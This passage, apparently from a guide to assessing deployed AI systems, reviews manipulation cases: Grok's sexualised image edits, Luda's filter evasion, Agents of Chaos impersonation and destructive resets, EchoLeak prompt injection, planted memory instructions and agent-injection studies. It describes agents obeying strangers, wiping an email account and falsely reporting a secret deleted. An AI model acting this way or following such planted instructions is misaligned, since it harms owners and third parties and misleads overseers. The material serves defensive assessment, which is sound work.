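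The random sample is so large that sampling error in the 65% figure is less than one percentage point. The estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 cases, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the AI tool would add to the uncertainty in both figures.

CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more than its sampling. It counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, along with sexual poses and similar content, and did not look at the requests. An image of an invented woman in a swimsuit would therefore count, as would a user's edited picture of himself in swimming trunks. The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH did not say how many of the images lacked the subject's consent.

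Two other groups measured roughly the same wave and got different shares. Conger and colleagues used two AI models, had people check a selection, and put the share of sexualised images of women at 41%, a deliberately cautious estimate. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of about 20,000 images.

Fontana and colleagues asked a narrower question about a later period, using 50,041 public conversations in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 where the user seemed to have asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher reviewed all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those lowers the share to 2.94%.

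| Measurement | Period | Unit | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Images | Photorealistic sexual or revealing images of anyone, real or invented | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Images | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations with an image | Explicit requests for intimate imagery of a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3% |

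The 65% and 3% in the table are not directly comparable. CCDH counted what images showed, while Fontana and colleagues counted what users had asked for and received. The later study also began five weeks after X's second restriction, when only paying users could generate images through the public account. It left out 1,436 conversations whose pictures were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed some of the worst. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable figure from before the restrictions and say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell.

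Their 3% does show that abuse continued after X had announced measures to prevent it. They confirmed about 41 cases a day in their sample alone, spread throughout the period. Part of the reason may be that a ban on revealing clothing is hard to enforce one request at a time, because each request can look harmless without the original photo and earlier edits for context. Soon after the January restrictions, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In the later sample, only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swimwear, while 54.1% involved some other or broader change to a sexualised outfit. Three-quarters combined at least two kinds of edit, such as a new costume and a different pose.

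The later cases also came from relatively few people. Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 cases to 839 users. The 170 who had made more than one such request accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active users for 20.3%. In the first week of January, banning people one by one would have been hopeless, and an operator could do far more by changing the feature. By March, action against nine accounts could have removed a fifth of the known cases, at least until their owners opened and paid for new ones.

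### How people normally use a public AI

Bobek and colleagues studied a period before the July failure and the image-editing wave, and use in their sample was much calmer. Harassment made up 0.4% of requests, and the median audience was 44 impressions. More than half of the requests asked for information or a fact-check, and 76.8% of users asked Grok only one question.

An assessor should take the harassment and audience figures seriously, but they have limits. An AI model sorted the requests into categories, and harassment was so rare that if the model wrongly labelled just 0.2% of ordinary requests as harassment, half of the recorded cases would be false. The model may also have missed some cases. The data exclude exchanges in which one of the posts had since disappeared, and those probably include some of the worst. The impression count covers only views of Grok's replies on X, so it leaves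 out people who saw a screenshot elsewhere.

The same data suggest that manipulators might also target Grok's fact-checking. In about 18% of requests, users asked Grok to verify a claim, and politics was the most common topic. When people use a bot to judge disputed claims, a political campaigner gains more from a calm, confident endorsement of a false claim than from an insult. The endorsement is also less likely to be noticed as manipulation, because it looks like an ordinary answer.

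An operator can't rely on other users to correct such an answer quickly. X lets volunteers attach corrections called Community Notes to posts, and shows a note publicly once enough people with different views rate it helpful. Most of the posts that people asked Grok about never got a helpful note. For those that did, the first one took a median of 21 hours after the post, which is longer than the faulty update of July 2025 was live. These notes were on users' posts rather than Grok's replies, so the delay is only a rough guide to how long correcting a reply would take.

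### Votes that influence what AI agents read

On most public platforms, votes and other reactions help determine which posts people see, and they can also determine what an AI reads. The clearest example is Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. It accepts only AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their owners with little supervision. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that these agents also work as personal assistants and coding tools outside the site. A manipulative post could therefore reach a program with access to someone's email or files.

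Moltbook's feeds rank posts by score, and most scores reflect very few votes. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), 53.9% of posts had no upvotes and 99.1% had no downvotes. So a few cooperating accounts can lift a post above most others, with little risk that anyone will downvote it.

Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, measured how much more visible such posts become. They compared posts that received a burst of activity, in which at least five agents commented or upvoted within ten minutes, with similar posts from the same community and period. Posts with bursts had 243% more exposure, or about 3.4 times as much, in snapshots of the site's feeds, which the researchers took only about twice a day. When they left out accounts that help to run the site, the difference fell to 105%. They rightly treat this as an association, because an interesting post would attract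 both quick reactions and lasting attention without any coordination.

There is better evidence that somebody was working through many accounts. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same block of code for minting a cryptocurrency token in 2,411 posts under 136 agent names. Other agents tended to give cryptocurrency posts lower scores, but not low enough to stop them. The same weakness could affect any public assistant that searches popular posts before it answers, even if all its users are human.

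### Questions to ask of a public deployment

Some countries require operators to look into matters like these before launch, but the following questions are worth asking anywhere.

- What does the model read besides the user's question? The list should include posts higher up in the thread, search results and the bot's own earlier replies. Asking the same neutral question under a friendly thread and under a hostile one is a quick check, and a large difference between the answers is a bad sign.

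- Who can change the bot's instructions, and what has to happen before a change goes live? If one employee can alter the system prompt on a Sunday without a test, the assessment is only good until the next Sunday.

- Can the operator stop an output before it becomes public? If review begins only after posting, the assessor should find out how long removal takes and whether it also deletes the underlying image file.

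- How many replies would the bot publish between the first alarm and a shutdown? At Tay's pace, a delay of three hours means 18,000 more. Someone should have the authority to switch the bot off at night and at weekends, and should have practised doing it.

- How far do the most widely seen replies travel? The operator should be able to give the audience for the top one in a thousand, along with quotes and reposts. An average or a median is not enough.

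- Who gets hurt if the bot does what a malicious user wants? An insult to the operator is embarrassing. A sexualised picture of a schoolgirl or a false accusation against a named person harms someone who never chose to use the product, and who needs a way to complain without opening an account.

- What share of the abuse comes from the ten most active accounts? A high share points towards bans and account linkage. If thousands of accounts have each tried something once, the operator should change the feature instead.

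- What are the company's own executives likely to do with it? A test team can imitate trolls, but it may not think to ask what happens when the owner, with more followers than anyone else on the network, posts a joke that millions of people can copy.

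## Assessing an AI in private messages and group chats

An attacker in a private chat has no immediate audience to impress, but fewer outsiders, such as journalists and researchers, can notice when the AI fails.

Suppose, for illustration, that one viewer in a thousand reports a harmful answer. A public answer with 10,000 viewers would then draw about ten reports. A private answer has only one viewer, so the operator can expect about one report for every thousand harmful answers, and fewer if most of those viewers wanted the answer. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a private assistant is safe.

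One-to-one chats and group chats need separate assessments. In a one-to-one chat, the assistant reads one person's messages, and the effect of a successful manipulation normally ends with the chat unless something from it is saved to the assistant's memory. In a group chat, the assistant reads messages from several people and has to keep track of who is speaking, whose instructions count and who will see the answer.

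### Lee Luda

On 23 December 2020, the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it in under three weeks, though DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021) puts the number at around 400,000. Users talked to Luda in private and discussed their chats with each other elsewhere.

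Oh writes in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* that a post about sexualising Luda appeared on 30 December on Arca.live, a mostly male forum. Users of such forums also posted guides to getting sexual replies, with screenshots as proof. Luda had a filter for banned words, but Asia Business Daily reported that some users got around it with euphemisms and others asked for instructions.

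In the payoff model, the forums' guides raised the chance of success by saving newcomers trial and error, and the screenshots raised the reward by giving private conversations an audience. None of the reports describes a planned attack, so this looks like a mixture of pooled methods and imitation. Jailbreak communities on Discord and Reddit share methods in much the same way, and Graphika's *Character Flaws* describes online communities that share them for harmful character chatbots.

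Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, wrote on 8 January that experience with earlier services had made it obvious that people would abuse the chatbot, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021). He also conceded that a keyword filter cannot prevent every inappropriate conversation. Testers could have found this weakness before launch by rewording requests that the filter blocked.

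Users needed even less effort to get hate speech from Luda. When they mentioned lesbians, it replied, "I really hate them, they look disgusting, and it's creepy." Oh reports that it was similarly hostile when users asked its opinion of pregnant women. Users probably had less influence over the bot than DW suggests when it describes Luda as "effectively hijacked by users". Kim said that Luda did not immediately learn from its conversations, and the company attributed the behaviour to its original training data. The country's privacy regulator later found that Luda chose its replies from about 100 million real messages written by women in their twenties. Some of those messages were presumably prejudiced, so users could get a hateful reply just by raising the subject.

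Nobody knows how common such replies were. Luda had 80 million conversations within a few days of its launch, according to Oh. If one in 100,000 had gone badly wrong, users would have had 800 to post on forums.

The privacy failure didn't depend on manipulation. Luda sometimes revealed real people's names, addresses and bank accounts to strangers. Scatter Lab had trained it on private chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging service. People had submitted these chats for analysis to the company's earlier apps, one of which gave dating advice. The other person in each chat hadn't agreed to let it be submitted or used for training.

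Scatter Lab suspended Luda on 11 January 2021, 19 days after its launch, after privacy allegations added to the outcry. On 28 April the regulator fined the company 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of privacy law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the regulator found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It also found that a clause in the apps' terms about "New Service Development" did not amount to explicit consent, and that the company had posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, revealing 22 names and 34 locations.

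In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered Scatter Lab to pay plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each, rejecting its argument that the training counted as scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The company appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

The private setting may have slowed the abuse, since Luda's first big scandal took a week to develop and Tay's took less than a day. But users still abused Luda in private chats, so privacy alone is less likely to explain the better reputation of XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot. Scatter Lab's logs would have shown thousands of separate conversations with similar requests, and anyone reading the forums could see what connected them.

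### Privacy and authority in a group

An assistant that knows private facts about its user has more ways to reveal them in a group chat than in a private message. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a grid of N recipients and K pieces of private information, in which every combination has to be appropriate. With 19 colleagues and five private facts, there are 95 combinations, and a mistake on any of them leaks private information.

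The researchers tested this with 562 simulated workplace chats. The assistant spoke for one employee and had notes that mentioned sensitive matters, such as a health condition or immigration status. Each chat ended with an ordinary work question from a colleague, such as one about scheduling. The researchers told the assistant either that only this colleague would see the reply or that the whole group would. Both versions included a note about who should not receive the sensitive information.

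| Model | Leaks in one-to-one chats | Leaks in group chats |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |

Six of the seven models, all but Llama 3.1 8B, leaked more in group chats than in private messages. Nobody in these chats was trying to extract a secret, so a determined group might extract more. One AI model wrote the conversations and another judged the leaks, so the gap between the two settings is more informative than the exact rates.

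Deciding whose instructions to follow is a different skill. Yang and colleagues tested it in simulated workplaces that stated each person's level of authority, which made the task easier. A group of friends has no such ranking, and in many real chats the model gets little more than each person's name. Even with the ranking, GPT-5.4 scored only 74.4 out of 100 at choosing which instructions to follow, although Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 96.9.

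The same study shows why an assistant shouldn't be judged by its privacy score alone: it can look very secure because it turns away the people it is supposed to serve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for protecting confidential data but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to it. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9 on the same measures.

### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in early 2026 in which twenty AI researchers talked to a small group of working AI agents and tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal assistants. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, memory files, access to a private server on the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine, where it could run commands. It could also edit its own instructions.

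Every agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it. The software identified the owner to the agent but gave it no reliable way to verify this. The study describes eleven cases, most of them failures.

#### Obeying people other than the owner

The agents did most of what strangers asked unless a request looked openly harmful. Two of them, Doug and Mira, ran commands and handled files for a researcher who had no authority over them. When a researcher claimed his request was urgent, a third agent, Ash, gave him a list of 124 emails and later the contents of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to pick out a social security number from its owner's email. When the researcher asked for the full email instead, Jarvis sent it with the number, bank account and medical details included. A safeguard that checks only the wording of a request will miss disclosures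 like these, so the system also has to check what the answer contains and whether the person asking is allowed to have it.

Ash harmed its owner while trying to keep someone else's secret. A researcher gave it a fictional password by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole email account, and the researcher approved. The reset destroyed Ash's local email setup, which the owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

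In another case, a researcher exploited a real mistake. Ash had named six people in a public post without their consent, and one of them rejected each remedy Ash offered, calling it inadequate. Ash eventually deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. It also said it would stop answering other people, though it often replied anyway. The owner ended the episode by telling Ash to stay.

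Strangers could also use up the owner's resources. Two agents told to keep replying to each other did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each disabled an email server. In another case, involving the model's provider rather than its users, Kimi's service repeatedly cut off answers about politically sensitive subjects, including a Hong Kong court case.

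#### Impersonating the owner

Discord users can change their display names, but each account keeps a permanent ID. When a researcher took the name of Ash's owner in a channel they had already been using, Ash noticed that the ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange there and accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted its memory and instruction files and gave the researcher administrative access.

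After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same method to make Ash spread a false accusation. The impostor claimed that a named person was planning violence and asked Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes several participants were asking about the message.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but an agent that also uses email or other services needs a way to recognise its owner there too. Yang and colleagues favour checking permissions outside the model, so that persuading the model isn't enough to gain access.

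#### Spreading between agents

Agents that exchange useful knowledge can pass on bad instructions in the same way. Doug, for example, taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked through differences between their machines. In a harmful case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added rules for invented holidays and a list of banned members.

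When prompted to consult the document, Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link to the document with another agent without being asked. The harmful instructions were in the document, so an operator who screened only the chat would have seen little more than a reminder to check the rules.

Warnings also spread. A researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira moved it. When their owner reminded them to handle their email, both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests.

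#### Attempts that failed

The agents resisted several well-known kinds of attack. One refused to spread instructions hidden in encoded text or an image, and more than 14 variations using fake administrator commands also failed. Agents refused to forge an email's sender or alter a bank account number in stored messages. In this study, ordinary conversation often worked where standard jailbreak formats did not, so testing only known jailbreaks could make an agent seem safer than it is.

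A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but their check was weak because they messaged that same Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the claim had been true. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation.

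#### Why there are no failure rates

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example. They count at least ten significant security breaches but did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate the success rate. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before someone found the private-channel method.

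The results also don't support a ranking of the two models. Many of the worst failures involved Ash, which ran on Kimi, but the researchers did not put every agent through the same attacks. The software was at an early stage, and the agents had far more freedom than most messaging assistants. An assessor can use the cases to decide what to test, but not to estimate how often a different product will fail.

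### What current assistants read and remember

Meta AI sees only the WhatsApp group messages that members send to it, so a planted instruction usually has no effect until someone sends it to the assistant. WhatsApp says that only a user or group participant can start an exchange with Meta AI, and advises people to send only what they are comfortable with it remembering.

WhatsApp's message summaries cover unread messages whose senders may never have addressed the AI. In principle, someone could write a message meant to distort the summary another member sees. WhatsApp's *Catch Up on Conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) explains that the feature is optional and off by default. People can also use the Advanced Chat Privacy setting to choose which chats AI features may use.

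Control over that setting matters in a hostile group. An administrator can stop other members from changing it by turning off their permission to edit group settings, according to EFF, an American digital rights organisation. In a one-to-one chat, neither person can stop the other from changing it.

ChatGPT's group chats took nearly the opposite approach. The model followed the whole conversation but did not use anyone's personal memory or create new memories, according to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025). Memory therefore couldn't leak private facts from a member's other chats or carry a manipulation from one chat to another. Starting a group from an existing chat still copied that conversation into the new group, so members had to check what was in it.

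Any member of a ChatGPT group chat could share the invitation link and remove anyone except the group's creator. Each answer counted towards the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was answering, so several attackers could have pooled their allowances. If any member was under 18, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI stopped people from creating or joining groups, and it is making existing ones read-only.

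An ordinary one-to-one chat can draw on material from outside the conversation, including text written by other people. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. An assessor should therefore test whether text from an email or an earlier chat can influence a later answer.

### What end-to-end encryption hides

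End-to-end encryption keeps WhatsApp and Meta from reading messages between the members of a chat, but Meta normally receives anything the members send to Meta AI.

| Information | What the company can see | What this means for defence |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between members | Nothing of the content | Members can plan an attack unseen |
| Messages sent to Meta AI in an ordinary chat | The content | Similar requests from many accounts may stand out |
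| A group's details | Phone numbers, name, description and picture | The company can ban a group on this evidence |
| Who writes to whom | No general log, but contacts become visible once it identifies abuse | It can trace connections afterwards |
| Unusual activity | Signs such as 1,000 messages a minute | It can catch crude automation but may miss a patient group |
| Messages in AI summaries | Nothing of the content, according to WhatsApp | Neither company can review what went wrong |

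Forty people could agree in an encrypted group to ask Meta AI the same misleading question. Meta would see the questions but not the agreement. If the group used the incognito mode that Meta has announced, Meta could not read the questions either, and would have to rely more on user reports, usage limits and tests before launch.

Scanning messages on people's phones before encryption could restore some of that view, but WhatsApp opposes this as a threat to privacy. An assessor shouldn't treat that privacy as a defect, because it is valuable to honest users, but the safety plan can't depend on logs the operator has promised not to keep.

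### Questions to ask of a private or group deployment

- How does the assistant recognise the person in charge? A tester should copy that person's display name and try a restricted request, first in the existing chat and then in a new one.

- Does it reveal more when the audience grows? Testers can give it a harmless secret and ask the same ordinary question alone and in a group. They should also check that people entitled to the information can still get it.

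- What outlasts the conversation? Try planting a harmless instruction and looking for its effects in another chat a week later. If the assistant saves links, the tester should edit the linked document in the meantime.

- Which actions can a persuasive stranger trigger? Deleting files, removing members and messaging every contact should require approval from a verified account, with a check that the model cannot override.

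- What would the operator see after an attack? Staff can find out by staging one with several accounts and trying to reconstruct it from the records they would really have.

- Who is reading the outside forums? That person needs to understand the users' language and slang, and be able to get a fix made over a holiday. The first widely noticed post about abusing Luda appeared the day before New Year's Eve.

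## Assessing an AI used inside an organisation

An employee who attacks a company's internal AI tool uses an account the employer issued. The employer can use logs to see who made each request, and the employee could lose their job. In the payoff model, these conditions made stealing a confidential file not worth the risk. Most organisations can therefore expect less deliberate manipulation from their staff than a public service gets from strangers, though some employees will still test the tool out of curiosity.

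The stakes are higher because of the data and systems the tool can reach. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can search a user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats to answer one question. Suppose someone saved a salary spreadsheet five years ago in a folder that the whole company can open, and nobody noticed because nobody looked. An employee who asks the assistant what managers earn may now get the answer in seconds, without manipulating anything. If the tool can also send messages or change records, it can act on a bad answer.

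The main attacker to plan for is the outsider from the payoff model, who has no job at the organisation to lose. A supplier, job applicant or stranger doesn't need to log in, because the tool may use an employee's access to follow instructions planted in a document, email or web page.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security start-up Aim Security privately told Microsoft that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one of its users an email. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak, relied on prompt injection. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence, but it contained instructions that Copilot followed when it later retrieved the email to help answer an employee's question. Sensitive information was then sent to a server the attacker controlled.

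The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, but the employee did have to use Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that the victim at least occasionally asks Copilot to do something like summarise recent emails, which is a normal use of the product.

Only employees can log in to Copilot, but a stranger's email can enter the model's input alongside the company's own documents. EchoLeak crossed the boundary between the two. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Although an outsider could direct what Copilot read, ordinary access controls would not have caught the attack, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed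 to read.

The attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's context at the time. Ravia lists the chat history, any files or messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. An attack on a finance director could therefore have harmed a company much more than the same attack on a new trainee.

Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack. It had a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a restriction on which websites Copilot's page could contact. The researchers got past all three. Detecting planted instructions was especially hard because business email is full of genuine instructions to compile, forward or summarise things. Ravia adds that, as far as the team knew, a customer's administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

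Microsoft took about five months to fix the Copilot flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman (2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*) that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. He considered five months very long for such a flaw and attributed the delay partly to the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June.

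Microsoft reported that nobody had exploited the flaw outside research, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim knew of no affected customers either. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from a working product, but the theft they describe was the researchers' own demonstration. The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring, because the attack concealed where its instructions had come from, leaving a victim with little to report, and outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's word. Aim sells protection against flaws of this kind, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming.

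Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text as untrusted, keeping it apart from internal documents, and making access depend on where text came from. Microsoft's patches reportedly included an option to keep external communications out of Copilot in some contexts. Using that option makes the assistant less useful, because a salesperson, for example, may want it mainly for customers' emails. A compromise would be to let the assistant summarise outside mail but stop it from opening internal files in the same answer.

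### Companies that plant recommendations

Some of the outsiders who plant instructions are respectable businesses. Microsoft (2026) investigated buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" on websites and in emails. Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves that instruction to its memory, it may favour the company in conversations weeks later.

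In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One came from a security vendor. The companies did not need to coordinate, because free tools and website plug-ins generate the requests. The makers advertise these tools as a way to get cited by AI systems. This is a pooled method, as described earlier, and account linkage would not detect it because the firms are unrelated. The requests can be identified by their wording instead, and Microsoft suggests searching company email and Teams messages for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

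Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people click a software firm's button and 2% of their assistants save the instruction. By installing a plug-in, the firm has made 40 assistants more likely to recommend it. If one of those 40 people chooses suppliers for a large company, a single contract could be worth many times the effort, which gives the firm an incentive to try. Leak-detection software would not flag the manipulation, because no confidential data leaves the buyer's company.

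Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked or how many purchases changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in Copilot. On the other hand, a count based on email misses buttons that appear only on websites.

Keeping outside text separate might have stopped EchoLeak, but it may not help here, because the planted sentence reaches the assistant as part of the user's own message and so looks like something the user wants. A better safeguard is for the assistant to ask the user before saving anything to memory and to show the exact sentence. Employees should also be able to see and delete what the assistant has already saved, as Copilot allows.

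### The AI tool in the Binance theft

An attacker can also reach an internal AI tool by taking over the computer of someone allowed to use it. Thieves who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 had first compromised an engineer's computer. On 20 October, nine days before the theft, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of systems belonging to two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

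Knowing users' identities helped little, because the thieves were working from a real employee's machine. In the payoff model, the intruder collects the reward while the employee risks dismissal.

Commentators disagree about how much the AI mattered. Landymore (2026) blamed it in an article headlined *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (vibe coding means letting an AI write most of one's software). Constantin opens by saying that the hackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets. But in her more detailed timeline, the tool helped them reach the two developers' systems, and they carried out the theft itself with stolen credentials and a malicious script.

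The security executive Ori Segal took a narrower view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He considered the use of the victim's own AI new but described every other step as conventional, saying that "none of it required a model". Segal isn't a neutral observer, because his company sells software for detecting suspicious activity on video calls and one of the compromises began with a fake job interview. Still, his account fits the known facts better than the headline does. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, also pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop.

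The AI programme may have mattered in a more ordinary way, through looser staff permissions. On 28 November, Binance's co-chief executive Yi He said that the company had loosened some permissions during its push to adopt AI that year, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*. Nobody has shown that this helped the thieves. If it did, a poor AI tool with too much access would have been as useful to them as a very capable one. To settle the dispute, it would help most to know whether the AI tool could do anything the engineer's own account could not. Binance now plans to limit employees to the information their jobs require and has invited three outside companies to audit its security.

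Segal also noticed a drawback of relying on the fear of dismissal. An employee who ran a malicious file during a fake job interview can't report it without admitting to job hunting on a company laptop. Segal had no evidence that anyone at Binance kept quiet for this reason, but the same problem could arise after any embarrassing mistake with an AI tool. He proposes that the company promise in advance not to punish people who come forward.

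### Comparing a forum, a file store and a workplace chat

These incidents involve different products and attackers, so they can't show whether an AI is easier to manipulate in one setting than in another. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from research on computer-use agents, which operate a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *Invisible Ink Threats*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested seven of these agents on copies of three services: a forum like Reddit, a file store and a workplace chat.

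In each trial, a user gave the agent an ordinary job, such as installing software with the help of advice found on the service. The advice also told the agent to do something that served an attacker, such as endorse the attacker's code repository, send out the contents of a private file or install an unrelated package. The researchers made many of these requests look harmless to test whether agents would miss an attack that resembled normal work. They showed every agent the planted text directly, so the results didn't depend on whether the agent would have found it unaided.

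Agents pursued the attacker's goal in 472 of 1,092 trials on the forum, 668 of 1,008 in the file store and 701 of 1,008 in the chat. The rates below, for four of the agents, combine the study's results for each type of goal.

| Agent | Forum | File store | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 14% | 51% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37% | 53% | 77% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53% | 68% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 89% | 76% |
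| All seven agents | 43.2% | 66.3% | 69.5% |

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The forum page was full of unrelated threads and comments, so an agent was more likely to overlook the planted text, whereas the file store and the chat displayed it prominently. In the chat, the agent was also talking to a simulated expert who worked for the attacker, and models tend to go along with someone who sounds authoritative.

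The second explanation points to the study's main weakness as a comparison. Only the chat had an attacker who could reply, so its 69.5% success rate mixes the effect of the setting with that of a conversation. The jobs also differed, because the researchers designed them to suit each service. An attack counted as successful if the agent showed that it intended to carry out the harmful instruction, even if it never finished. The forum also had more of the goals that agents seldom pursued, but giving it the same mix as the other two services would raise its rate by only one or two points.

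MiniMax M3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both did better in the chat than on the forum, which is a further reason for caution. An assessor who knows only the average could easily misjudge a particular product.

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) had already compared the same three kinds of service, using 864 test cases and more destructive goals, such as deleting important files. They planted the chat messages in advance instead of simulating a live attacker, and counted an attack as successful only if the damage happened. They too found that attacks succeeded most often in the chat. They suggest this is because agents trust a direct message more than a public comment, and because sending data to someone is natural in a messaging program.

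Stealing data was easier in the chat than on the forum or in the file store. GPT-4o tried to steal data in 88% of the relevant cases on the forum and 73% in the file store, but never succeeded. In the chat it always tried, and succeeded 30% of the time. The chat's higher success rate therefore partly reflects what the agents were able to do, and a more capable agent might have leaked the data in all three settings.

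OpenAI's Operator was an exception, because with its safety checks switched on, attacks on it succeeded most often in the file store. Most of the other agents had fairly similar results in the file store and on the forum, unlike the agents in the later study. Together, the two studies give an assessor reason to test direct messages especially thoroughly, but not to assume that a forum is safer than a shared folder.

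The experiments also provide little evidence about public deployments in general, because the test forum had no crowd, no votes and nobody hoping to go viral. They measured how an agent treats text once it is on the screen, not how many people would try to put it there, which depends on the incentives discussed earlier.

#### Human approval and other controls

Many companies plan to have an employee approve anything risky. The two studies reach opposite results on this because they make different assumptions about how that employee behaves. Liao and colleagues found that 7.6% of attacks succeeded assuming the person stopped every attack that Operator's checks flagged, and 30.9% succeeded assuming the person approved everything.

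Zhang and colleagues had an AI model play a novice, who approved between 55% and 83% of the requests, depending on the agent and service. Three real people without expertise approved 69% to 77%. In all eight combinations of agent and service tested, more attacks succeeded with the approval step than without it, by 7.8 percentage points on average. Three of the increases were only about three points and could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that approval helped. Perhaps the user's approval removed any doubt the agent had.

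People will probably refuse to send the payroll file to a stranger, but they are much less likely to know whether a software package is necessary. An approval step should therefore show where the request came from and what data it involves, and a specialist should decide on technical changes.

Every agent resisted attacks better when users set out the steps to follow instead of just stating a goal. Attack success rates fell by between 15 and 30 points, although in the chat some kinds of attack worked as well as before or better. Software that scans for planted instructions was tested on 50 of the hardest cases in Liao and colleagues' collection, and the best version detected only 30%.

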